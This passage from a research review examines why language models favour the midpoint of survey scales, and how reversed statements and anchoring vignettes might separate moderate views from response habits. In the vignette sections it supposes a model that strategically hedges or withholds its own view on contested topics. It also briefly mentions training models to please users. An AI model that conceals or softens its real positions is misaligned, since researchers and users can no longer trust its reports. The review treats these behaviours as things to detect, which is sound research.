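An even split of this kind is weak evidence of pluralism, because a model can produce it by responding to the answer letters and ignoring the answers. The researchers found similar results with opinion surveys, which avoid the objection that census questions are unfair to a model that has no sex or health insurance and is given no person to describe. One collection of these surveys covered about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. Models looked most similar to the populations whose own answers were most evenly spread. This offers another explanation for a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models without instruction training best matched lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. These groups' answers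 came closest to an even split among the income, political and religious groups in that survey.

A model that spreads its answers evenly over a fine scale and one that always answers at the midpoint score differently across countries. If a researcher measures how far answers would have to move to match a country's, the even spread scores 0.75 with both the divided country and a country where everybody is in the middle. The midpoint model scores 0.5 with the first and 1.0 with the second. A real model is therefore worth comparing with both baselines. The deviation ratio that Sukiennik and colleagues use makes a related correction, but its baseline is the average country.

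More recent models don't necessarily spread their answers evenly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the probability a model assigns to each answer letter with the percentages it states when asked to give one for each option. On a scale of spread from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (an even split), people in the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. For three models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the letter probabilities were much more concentrated than people's answers, at 0.17 to 0.51, while the stated percentages were more evenly spread, at 0.83 to 0.87.

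This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. Liu and colleagues did not average over different answer orders, so some of the concentration could come from a preference for particular answer letters. The two methods also gave different most likely answers for about a third or more of the questions. A model can therefore score well on its stated percentages even if it doesn't usually give the answer with the highest percentage.

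Mongolia had the second-highest similarity to OLMo-3.1-32B among 66 countries and regions, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. This happened because the model's stated percentages were flat. Comparing its scores with those of an even split helps explain why.

| Distribution | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal percentage for every option | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
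| OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |

The model appears equally close to Mongolia and the United States, but its similarity exceeds that of an even split across the options by 0.092 for the United States and by only 0.025 for Mongolia. People's answers in Mongolia are spread widely over the options, so an even split already resembles them. Most of the model's similarity to Mongolia therefore requires no information about Mongolian views.

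Liu and colleagues then combined the stated percentages with the letter probabilities, giving more weight to the answers a model would actually produce. Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across six models. But the United States stayed near the top for every model, and Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed near the bottom. Flat percentages can explain some surprising matches in the middle of the ranking, but not the tilt towards the United States that the same researchers had found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*.

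## Do models favour the middle of the scale, and can reversed questions show why?

Language models favour the middle of the scale, at least when researchers ask them to answer a survey as particular people. They choose the midpoint almost twice as often as people do, and they rarely choose either end. Reversing the wording of a question can show that a model agrees with whatever it reads, but not whether its middle answers come from moderate views or from a habit of choosing the middle.

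### How researchers measure response styles

Researchers measured response styles in people long before anyone surveyed a language model. *Response Styles in Marketing Research*, a standard reference published by Hans Baumgartner and Jan-Benedict Steenkamp in 2001, used consumer surveys from 11 European countries. Researchers usually measure extreme responding as the share of a person's answers at either end of the scale, and midpoint responding as the share exactly in the middle. The midpoint measure only works on scales with a middle option. The World Values Survey's scale from 1 to 10 has none, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count 5, 6 or both.

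A high score on either index doesn't prove that the respondent habitually answers that way. Someone who answers 3 out of 5 to every question about their job may have an average job. Calculating the indices over many questions on unrelated subjects reduces this problem, because few people are moderate about everything.

Measuring acquiescence requires statements with opposite meanings. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy change" might enjoy change or might agree with every statement, and a reverse-keyed item such as "I don't like changes" helps to tell which. The balanced index of acquiescence uses answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is the mean of the average forward-keyed answer and the average reverse-keyed answer, minus 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to the forward statements and 2 to the reversed ones scores 0, while one who answers 4 to both scores 0.25.

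These habits differ between countries. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students used the midpoint more than the North Americans did, and the Americans used the ends most, but these differences did not change how the countries' average answers compared. In 2004, Hester van Herk and colleagues found that people in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and gave more extreme answers than people in Britain, France and Germany. A model that overuses the midpoint could therefore look closer to a country where people do the same, even if it has nothing else in common with them.

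### What 37 models did when they imitated employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured response styles in 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their audit, published in August, used a 68-question survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in 2020. The questions covered work performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change, all on five-point or seven-point scales with a midpoint. For each of 100 employees, the models received a profile of 11 facts, such as age, education and sector, and filled in the questionnaire as that person, without access to the person's real answers.

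People chose an end of the scale for 27% of their answers and the midpoint for 21%. On average, the models used the ends 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. Their answers also varied less from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points within a questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for people.

Acquiescence was a smaller problem. The average model agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 of the standard deviation between people. The table shows how some of the models differed from the human sample.

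| Model | Use of the ends (percentage points) | Use of the midpoint (percentage points) | Acquiescence (human standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −14 | +5 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −15 | +6 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | −23 | +10 | +0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | −24 | +17 | +0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −26 | +23 | −0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −27 | +27 | −0.36 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | −26 | +29 | +1.26 |

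All 37 models used the midpoint of the scale more than people did and the ends less. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never chose an end. But a model that overuses the midpoint does not necessarily agree too much. All six Claude models used the midpoint far more than people did, but agreed with statements slightly less.

The prompt had already told the models to use the full scale, because several had defaulted to 3 out of 5 in pilot runs without that instruction. The figures may understate how often the models would choose the midpoint without it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also gave six models a stronger instruction to include the extremes and vary their answers as a real person would. Midpoint use fell only from 37% to 32%, and use of the extremes rose from 4% to 10%. Showing the models three real people's completed questionnaires had almost no effect.

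Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated the exercise in October with 47 text-generating models, 11 of them newer. The median model chose the midpoint for 38% of its answers and an endpoint for 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the midpoint 45% of the time and almost never chose an endpoint. The newer models' answers also varied less between imitated employees than the older models' did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

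The October paper also corrects the acquiescence index in the first version of the August audit, which subtracted the reversed average from the forward average instead of taking their mean. Subtracting gives zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and a high score for one who follows the content of the statements. The first version also compared reversed human answers with unreversed model answers. These errors made GPT-5.4 mini appear 1.29 human standard deviations more acquiescent than people; the corrected figure is 0.21. The figures above come from the audit's revised version, which uses the corrected index.

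### Why imitation itself could produce middling answers

All these models had very little information about the people they were simulating. A statistical model fitted to other employees' answers, using the same profile facts, predicted a person's answers only 1.0% better than a forecast that ignored the profile. With so little information, a model can't predict which employee will choose a 5, so its best single guess is usually the typical answer.

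In one part of the August audit, 31 models each imitated the same 30 employees 20 times. When these employees rated "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5, eight answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts to imitate people from this group. That was a sensible guess for nearly everyone, but it removed the variation between them. Guessing the typical answer explains well why models give few extreme answers, but it explains the extra midpoints only on questions where the midpoint is typical.

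The October paper gives more evidence that some of the compression comes from making a model give one answer. It tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every point on the scale instead of writing text. For one employee and the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a model called Jev 1.13 gave probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% to the five options. The expected answer is 3.15, and rounding it to 3 discards the 30% chance of a 4. For all 14 models, the average of the full probabilities was much closer to the employees' answers than the rounded answers were.

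Running ordinary text-generating models repeatedly doesn't recover this variety. When the 31 models imitated the same person 20 times, their answers to a question varied far less than different employees' answers did, so the models seem to portray each person in much the same way every time.

Neither study shows how a model answers when it isn't imitating anyone. The questions are about work, which is a much less contentious subject than abortion or religion. The human data also come from only one country. The results make it more plausible that midpoint responding contributes to flat profiles, but they don't measure how much.

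### Separating a trait from a bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models a personality questionnaire of 300 statements and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They presented each statement in a new conversation and told the model to act as a respondent, without giving it a particular person to imitate. Ten of the models were commercial, such as Claude and GPT-5.4, and the other 46 had open weights and at most 70 billion parameters.

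The questionnaire measures five traits, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are roughly balanced for each. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reversed. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with a simple equation:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The keying is +1 for a forward statement and −1 for a reversed one. The trait is the respondent's real position on the scale. The bias is a constant push towards higher or lower answers, and the noise is whatever varies from item to item.

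Suppose a respondent has a trait of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0.5. Ignoring noise, the respondent averages 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on the forward statements and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on the reversed ones. The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes both the same way, so a researcher can work backwards:

- Half the difference between the averages is (4.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 1. Adding the midpoint of 3 gives the trait, 4.
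- Half their sum is (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 3.5. Subtracting the midpoint gives the bias, 0.5.

The same reasoning works across many respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, so the two are negatively correlated. The correlation is positive if they differ mainly in bias, because bias shifts both averages in the same direction.

| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
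| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The correlation also gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. If trait and bias are unrelated and there is little noise, this share is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, it is 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

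Five models gave the same number for every statement, but removing them left all the correlations positive, between 0.55 and 0.74. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The commercial models had about half the average bias of the open ones in a wider set of tests that included attitudes to risk, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the bias was not always towards agreement. Training models to please users can't easily explain the whole pattern, because a general tendency to agree should have pushed them all the same way.

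A bias like this can make a questionnaire look reliable when it isn't. Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to related statements are consistent, with values close to 1 when they are. On scales with few or no reversed statements, the models had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as very good. On balanced scales, their answers were barely consistent. The World Values Survey's questions about what is justifiable have no reversed versions, so high consistency on them would not rule out a bias towards high or low numbers.

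### What the 81–90% does and doesn't mean

The percentages describe differences between models, not what makes up each answer. If every model had an agreeableness of 4.5 and only bias differed, bias would account for all the variation between models, even though each model's answers would mostly reflect its agreeableness.

This distinction also explains an apparent conflict with the August audit. When a model imitated different employees, its average answers to forward and reversed questions were negatively correlated, as people's are. This was true of all 31 models, with an average correlation of −0.52. If a model's bias stays about the same whoever it imitates, differences between the imitated employees must come from the trait, which varies with their profiles. A model's answers can therefore vary mainly in the trait from one imitated employee to another, but differ from other models'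 answers mainly in bias.

The models' estimated personality traits clustered near the midpoint of all five scales, and Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles are largely artefacts of the questionnaire. The results therefore don't show that models share one strong trait. The clustering could mean that the models have moderate traits, that they have no stable traits, or that they report their traits as closer to the middle than they are. The study's equation has no term for the last possibility, and Meyer and colleagues leave midpoint and extreme responding to future work.

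### Misread statements, option order and yes/no questions

Misreading is one of several possible causes of a high bias estimate. If a model's trait is 4 but it overlooks the "not" in reversed statements, it will answer 4 to both regular and reversed statements, and the calculation will wrongly give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. Meyer and colleagues checked for this by limiting the reversed statements to those without negation. This changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so misreading is unlikely to explain their main result.

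It seems to explain some results in the October paper. Microsoft-Decision-1, one of the 14 decision models, gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86, while the employees averaged 1.86. Its answers to forward statements were fairly close to theirs, but its answers to reversed ones were far too high. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think the model misread most negated statements as positive.

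The bias estimate can also combine several preferences. If 1 means "disagree" and 5 means "agree", a respondent who likes to agree, one who likes large numbers and one who likes the last option will all answer 5. Reversing the statement doesn't distinguish between them. Reversing the answer scale, so that 1 means "agree", at least separates agreement from a preference for large numbers. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, some scales looked reliable only when they lacked reversed statements, and reversing the answer scale for every item did not fix this. They suggest reversing it for half the items, which might separate trait from bias without any rewording, but nobody has tested this on their questionnaires.

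Yes/no questions need similar precautions. A model that says yes to both "Is divorce sometimes justifiable?" and "Is divorce always wrong?" has contradicted itself, but asking only one of the questions would not reveal this. Meyer and colleagues applied the same idea to choices between gambles by labelling the riskier gamble A in some problems and B in others. A model that always picks B then looks cautious in some problems and reckless in the rest.

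Studies of people are a poor guide to which of these details affect models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a 2024 study by Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues, which found that models did not reproduce human response biases such as acquiescence, but did react to wording changes that don't affect people's answers.

### Why two middle averages remain ambiguous

Reversed statements are good at detecting acquiescence because a respondent who agrees with everything gives conflicting answers. They are less useful for detecting a respondent who always chooses the midpoint, because those answers don't conflict. The table shows the results of the calculation for four pairs of averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

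| Forward average | Reversed average | Estimated trait | Estimated bias | What could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | A clear position |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Acquiescence, or misreading the reversed statements |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | A moderate position, or always choosing the midpoint |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | A mild position, or a stronger one reported as milder |

In the third row, a respondent with a moderate view of divorce answers 3, "neither agree nor disagree", to both a statement in favour of it and a statement against it. A respondent who has a firm view but always answers 3 gives the same answers. Their averages are identical, so no calculation based on those averages can distinguish them.

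The fourth row is a case of scale compression. To represent it, the equation needs one more term, a compression factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the respondent's distance from the midpoint:

answer = midpoint + keying × compression × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

A factor of 1 means the respondent reports positions in full, 0.5 means they report half the distance from the midpoint, and 0 means they always choose the midpoint, apart from bias and noise. Half the sum of the two averages still gives the bias, because the compressed trait cancels out. But half the difference now gives compression factor × (trait − midpoint), and different factors and traits can give the same product. For example, averages of 3.5 and 2.5 fit a trait of 3.5 with a factor of 1, a trait of 4 with a factor of 0.5, and a trait of 5 with a factor of 0.25.

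Asking more questions of the same kind reduces the noise but doesn't separate the two parts, because each question contains the same product. If the factor is 0, the answers contain no information about the trait.

In the October results, the employees' forward average was 2.00 points above their reversed average on the two scales with reversed statements, while the median text-generating model had a gap of 1.20. The models might have imitated the employees' attitudes correctly but reported them at 60% of their strength, or they might equally have given the employees weaker attitudes and reported those in full.

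Compression could also affect the 81–90% figure. Suppose the variance of a trait across models is four times the variance of their bias, so that bias accounts for 20% of the total. If every model reports its trait at a quarter of its strength, the trait's variance shrinks by a factor of 16 and the share due to bias rises to 80%. The models' underlying traits would differ as much as before. Bias would still account for most of the differences in their answers, so the warning against trusting their questionnaire profiles would still hold, but the 80% share wouldn't show that the models had hardly any traits to measure.

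### What answers on other topics can rule out

Reversed statements can't determine the compression factor, but firm answers on other topics limit how small it can be. Suppose a single model had the same compression and bias on every topic and gave the average ratings from *LLMs and Cultural Values*: 8.71 for homosexuality, 1.40 for parents beating children and 5.59 for abortion, on the scale from 1 to 10.

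The two firm answers are 7.31 points apart. Bias can't contribute to that gap, because subtracting one answer from the other cancels it out. Two positions on this scale can differ by at most 9 points, so the compression factor must be at least 7.31 / 9, or about 0.81. The model's answer of 5.59 on abortion would then reflect an underlying position between about 5.2 and 6.9, so a habit that affects every topic equally could not have produced that answer from a firm view.

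A model might favour the middle of the scale on only some topics. For example, it might report its views on homosexuality in full but compress its views on abortion almost to the midpoint, as we would expect if it were strategically hedging on a sensitive subject. Reversing the abortion question would not distinguish this from a moderate view, because both would give the same middle averages for the two versions. Telling them apart requires other information, such as how the model rates a fixed description of someone else's position (an anchoring vignette), or how it responds to milder and stronger statements on the same subject, which can be analysed with an item response model.

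## Can anchoring vignettes show what a model means by a middle answer?

Anchoring vignettes can show whether a model shifts its answers towards the middle of a scale, but they can't show whether it is withholding a view. An anchoring vignette describes a hypothetical person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone rates the same person, differences between the ratings mostly reflect how people use the scale. Survey researchers have used the method on people for more than twenty years. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study using it on a language model, although several studies come close.

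### Who has more say in government?

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the method with political efficacy, the feeling of having a say in government. In surveys from 2002, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico rated how much say they had, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did. This is hard to believe, because Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

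The respondents also rated five imaginary people who all lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at one end, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses, at the other end, can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Jane is in the middle. An opposition party has promised to help her, but she thinks it is bound to lose.

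The simplest correction replaces people's ratings of themselves with their positions relative to the three vignettes. Someone who rates themselves below Moses gets a 1, level with Moses a 2, between Moses and Jane a 3, and so on up to 7 for above Alison. Suppose two people both rate themselves 3 out of 5, and both put Moses lower and Alison higher. If one gives Jane a 2 and the other a 4, the first person is above Jane and gets a 5, while the second is below her and gets a 3.

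This recoding uses only the order of the ratings, so the steps on the scale don't have to be equal. It loses information when a respondent gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, because the new score may then be a range.

After the correction, Mexico came out ahead. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated themselves below Moses.

Since there is no independent measure of political efficacy, King and colleagues also tried the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure. The average person in their Chinese sample could see at 6 metres what someone with normal vision sees at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres in Slovakia. People's own ratings barely differed between the countries, but adjusting them with the vignettes showed that the Chinese respondents saw less well. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from only two countries and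 from a trait much less contested than a view on divorce. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a list of frequently asked questions from the method's developers, slightly overstates the result by reporting that people's own ratings put the countries in the wrong order, when the 2004 figures were practically level.

### Two assumptions and a statistical model

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each respondent uses the same standard to rate themselves and the people in the vignettes, though the standard can differ between respondents. *Vignette equivalence* means that all respondents understand a vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

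King and colleagues describe how equivalence can fail. They considered describing a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 km, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa found the idea of running such a distance so odd that they doubted the runner's sanity. These people would have judged the runner less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

The recoding works only for respondents who have rated the vignettes, which makes interviews longer. King and colleagues therefore also offer a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some of them. It assumes that people perceive their own position with some random noise and then turn it into an answer:

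perceived position = actual position + noise

answer = k, if the perceived position lies between threshold k − 1 and threshold k

The thresholds are the points at which a respondent switches from one answer to the next. They can vary with characteristics such as country, age and education, just as "elderly" might start at 40 in a country where few people reach old age and much later elsewhere. Without vignettes, it is hard to tell whether people in a country give high answers because their positions are high or because their thresholds are low. The statistical model gives each vignette the same actual position for everyone, so if Chinese respondents rate Moses higher than Mexicans do, it attributes the difference to their thresholds. It then applies those thresholds to people's ratings of themselves, a step that relies on response consistency.

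In a standard analysis without vignettes, the Chinese respondents had 0.67 units more political efficacy than comparable Mexicans, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise. With vignettes, they had 0.36 units less. The Chinese respondents' threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.06 units lower, so they needed very little influence to choose the higher answer.

### Do the assumptions hold for people?

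One objection is that vignettes only move the problem back a step, because people also differ in how they rate the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* replies that the method relies on this. The vignettes need to attract the same distortion as the self-ratings, so that subtracting one from the other leaves the actual position:

corrected answer = actual position + (distortion in self-rating − distortion in vignette ratings)

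Even if the two distortions differ, the developers expect the difference to be smaller than the original distortion, because both come from the same person. This is plausible for a general habit of using the scale, but not for a bias that applies only to oneself. The developers give the example of people with an inferiority complex, who would rate themselves below a hypothetical person in the same situation, but they consider such cases extreme.

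Psychologists have also found that people judge themselves and others differently. The developers of anchoring vignettes respond that this happens because people usually know less about others, whereas a vignette contains everything needed to rate the person in it. This addresses the problem of missing information, but not the problem of respondents who know their own position and prefer not to reveal it.

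Direct tests have produced less favourable results. *Slipping anchor?* proposes tests of both assumptions. If the perceived difference between two vignettes varies systematically between groups, the groups don't understand the vignettes in the same way. Testing response consistency requires objective measures of the trait, independent of people's own reports. In data on older people in England, these tests rejected both assumptions for mental and physical functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

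In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues designed a test of whether people rate themselves and others by the same standard, without using objective measures. Members of an internet panel described and rated their own health. In a later interview, they rated vignettes without being told that these described their own health. If people apply the same standard to themselves and others, the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically.

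*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, which uses evidence from Qatar, adds the criticism that studies often reduce "culture" to a variable for the respondent's country. Such a study can correct a comparison between China and Mexico without explaining why respondents in the two countries use different standards, and it can miss differences between people in the same country.

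### What the vignettes would reveal about a model

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and people place three vignettes about divorce at 2, 5 and 8. If the model rates them 4, 5 and 6, it has compressed the scale to a third, because positions 6 points apart have come out only 2 points apart. A researcher can undo this by adapting a simple formula from King and colleagues:

position = 2 + 6 × (own answer − rating of lowest vignette) / (rating of highest vignette − rating of lowest vignette)

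If the model's own answer is 6, its position is 2 + 6 × (6 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 8, so an answer that looks mild represents a strong view. Reversed statements could not show this because they left both the position and the compression factor unknown. The table shows this case and four others.

| Ratings of the vignettes at 2, 5 and 8 | Own answer | Corrected position | What could explain the answers |
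| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 5, 6 | 6 | 8 | A strong view on a compressed scale |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5, or roughly 3.5 to 6.5 with rounding | A fairly moderate view, or a withheld one |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Unknown | Always choosing the midpoint |
| 8, 5, 2 | 3 | 7 | Reading the scale backwards |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 5 | A moderate view, or a withheld one |

The second row gives a range because a model that must answer in whole numbers would give a 5 for any position that compression moves to between 4.5 and 5.5. The formula can't be used in the third row because it would require dividing by zero, but the researcher still learns that the 5 shouldn't count as a moderate opinion.

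The last row matters most for judging evenhandedness. The model has used the scale as people do, which rules out compression in its ratings of others, yet its own answer is still 5. A model with a moderate view of divorce would answer this way, and so would one that leans towards 8 but withholds that view when asked about itself.

Such withholding breaks the first assumption, because the model reports other people's positions in full but not its own. The distortion is −3 in its self-rating and 0 in its vignette ratings, so the corrected answer is 8 + (−3 − 0) = 5, which still contains the whole error. The correction can also mislead a researcher who takes accurate vignette ratings as proof that the model rated itself just as accurately.

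The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A model might be cautious about attributing strong views to strangers but report its own view accurately. If it rated the vignettes 4, 5 and 6 and truthfully answered 6 for itself, the formula would wrongly turn its mild view into an 8.

Vignettes could still help identify a model with no stable position. If its vignette ratings stay the same across prompts but its own answers keep changing, the changes probably don't come from how it reads the scale. The comparison works best if the model rates each vignette in a new conversation, so that it can't adjust one rating to fit another.

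Researchers could also adapt the test by Kapteyn and colleagues by asking a model to describe its view of divorce in its own words, attributing that description to a named person, and having the model rate it in a new conversation. If the model had rated itself 5 but rated the description 8, it would have used the scale differently for itself and for others. A model that also hedged in the description would pass, so the test could detect hedging only when it appeared in the model's rating of itself but not in its description.

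### How models rate people and texts

The nearest evidence comes from *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), which asked 34 models to rate descriptions of 12 imaginary students. Five questions, on scales from 1 to 7, covered how likeable and easy to get on with each student seemed. Each model's ratings were very stable over three runs, and the models largely agreed on the order of the students, but they used the scale differently. One model's average rating was 3.87 and another's was 5.09, and the models' standard deviations ranged from 1.10 to 2.41.

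Mahmud and colleagues then compared 14 models with 198 people, using shorter versions of six of the descriptions. The table shows average ratings for the versions with the characters' genders swapped. The pattern was similar for the originals.

| Type of description | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 |

The gap between the attractive and unattractive descriptions was 4.01 points for the models and 2.78 for people, so the models spread their ratings further apart on this task. In contrast, the models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked to imitate employees rarely used the ends of the scale. Models therefore don't avoid the ends in every rating task. The difference may be that the descriptions contained everything needed for a rating, while the employee profiles did not, so the models had to guess.

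The comparison has limits. People disagreed with one another, which pulls their averages towards the middle. Another model drafted the descriptions, which may have made them unusually clear. The models also never rated themselves, so the results don't test response consistency.

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o to rate 69 short human-written answers on subjects such as satisfaction and trust. Each answer had an expected rating from 1 to 5. With general scale labels, Claude chose the expected rating 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%, and neither was ever more than one point off.

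Claude also wrote 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and then rated them. Its ratings matched the intended ones 73% of the time and were 0.23 points too low on average. The errors did not pull its ratings towards the middle. The average error was close to zero at both ends of the scale and largest for answers meant to be a 2, which Claude rated 0.66 points too low, further from the midpoint. Vera Pichardo reports "variance compression", meaning that the models' errors varied less than those of a different rating method.

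If this result holds for values, a model's middling number would usually reflect middling text, and we would then need to find out why the text was middling. One of the human answers was "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", with an expected rating of 3. That rating makes sense for the likelihood of buying something, but on a question about values it would score a noncommittal answer as a moderate one.

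### Could a model be cautious about the vignettes too?

A model that avoids taking a position on abortion might also avoid strong ratings of other people's positions on it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern, although it used a different kind of vignette. Its vignettes describe people or situations with randomly varied characteristics, and the respondent makes a judgment, such as whether to hire an applicant. This format makes human respondents less likely to give socially acceptable answers, because it disguises what the researchers want to know.

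Weeber and colleagues tested eleven models and found that those trained to follow instructions often favoured marginalised groups. Some, for example, rated people from Syria better on social closeness than people from Poland. Yet negative biases towards marginalised groups persisted in tests that mentioned those groups less explicitly. The researchers suspect that explicit mentions trigger behaviour learned in training.

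Anchoring vignettes can correct for a model's caution if the model pulls its ratings of its own position and everyone else's towards the middle by the same proportion, because response consistency then holds. If the model is more cautious about itself, the correction removes only part of the distortion. Asking what the person in the vignette thinks, rather than whether that person is right, should give the model less reason for caution.

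### When the labels on the scale change

Vignette ratings can also show whether a model has misunderstood the scale. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, imitate people from 30 countries. Most questions gave only a numeric range, such as "0-10". Qwen ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 of 42 questions, and on 10 of those a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. It did worst on the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In a further test of 22 questions, labeling the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem for both models.

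A model that misread the scale in this way would also tend to rate vignettes in reverse order, as in the fourth row of the earlier table. Researchers could then spot the mistake without knowing the model's own views.

Wording can matter even when the direction is clear. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) replaced a scale from 1 to 10 with ten verbal expressions when models rated how tasks had affected them. The two versions agreed more closely for larger models such as Claude and GPT. Using Google's older PaLM models, Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026) corrects a benchmark based on the World Values Survey for models' preference for some answer labels regardless of meaning.

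Translation makes labels harder to compare. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models assessed political figures more positively on average in Arabic and Chinese than in other languages. The researchers could not tell whether "very positive" meant the same in Chinese as in English, so they chose not to rescale the scores. Having models rate the same vignettes in both languages would help to answer this, provided the translations described the same positions.

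*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tests nine models on World Values Survey questions with 11 changes to the phrasing and answer options. Applying the same changes to the vignettes would show whether a correction that works with one version of a scale also works with another.

### Writing vignettes about contested values

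King and colleagues recommend concrete descriptions that differ only in the trait being measured, with characters who otherwise resemble the respondent. For divorce, a set might look like this:

- Ana thinks a married couple must stay together even if one of them is violent.
- Bea thinks divorce is acceptable after violence, but for no other reason.
- Carla thinks it is also acceptable after an affair, but not because a couple have grown apart.
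- Dina thinks it is acceptable whenever a couple have tried for a year to solve their problems.
- Eva thinks it is acceptable whenever either partner wants it.

The model would first rate its own view, then answer "How justifiable does Ana think divorce is?" and the same question about each of the others, in random order and on the same scale. The names could change to suit each country.

Values are harder to describe than access to clean water. Two people might accept divorce in the same circumstances, but one might consider it a serious wrong in all other cases and the other a minor one. The list above varies only the circumstances, so a researcher studying how wrong people consider divorce would need another set of vignettes. Respondents may also consider details the vignettes leave out, such as whether the couple have children or the wife could support herself. If these details matter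 more in some countries than in others, the vignettes are no longer equivalent.

People in every country would have to rate the vignettes before any model did. Researchers would ask a small group in each country to explain how they understood the vignettes, then check that people in a larger sample ranked them in the same order. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) offers methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. The checks should also compare groups within each country, such as religious and secular people, who may disagree about what a vignette implies as much as people from different countries do.

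A country similarity profile based on vignettes also needs these human ratings to correct people's answers, not only the model's. Otherwise, if Dutch and Pakistani respondents use the scale differently, the profile would compare the model's corrected answers with two sets of uncorrected ones.

Another useful vignette would describe a character who says that people disagree about divorce and declines to give an opinion. If respondents put this character at the midpoint, alongside someone with a moderate view, the scale cannot distinguish noncommitment from moderation. Researchers could avoid this by offering "takes no position" as a separate answer, both for the vignettes and for the model's own view.

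## Can item response models separate a moderate view from an avoided answer?

Item response models can separately measure how often a language model avoids taking a side and which side it takes otherwise. They can't show why it chose a midpoint answer unless the questionnaire includes statements that a moderate would agree with.

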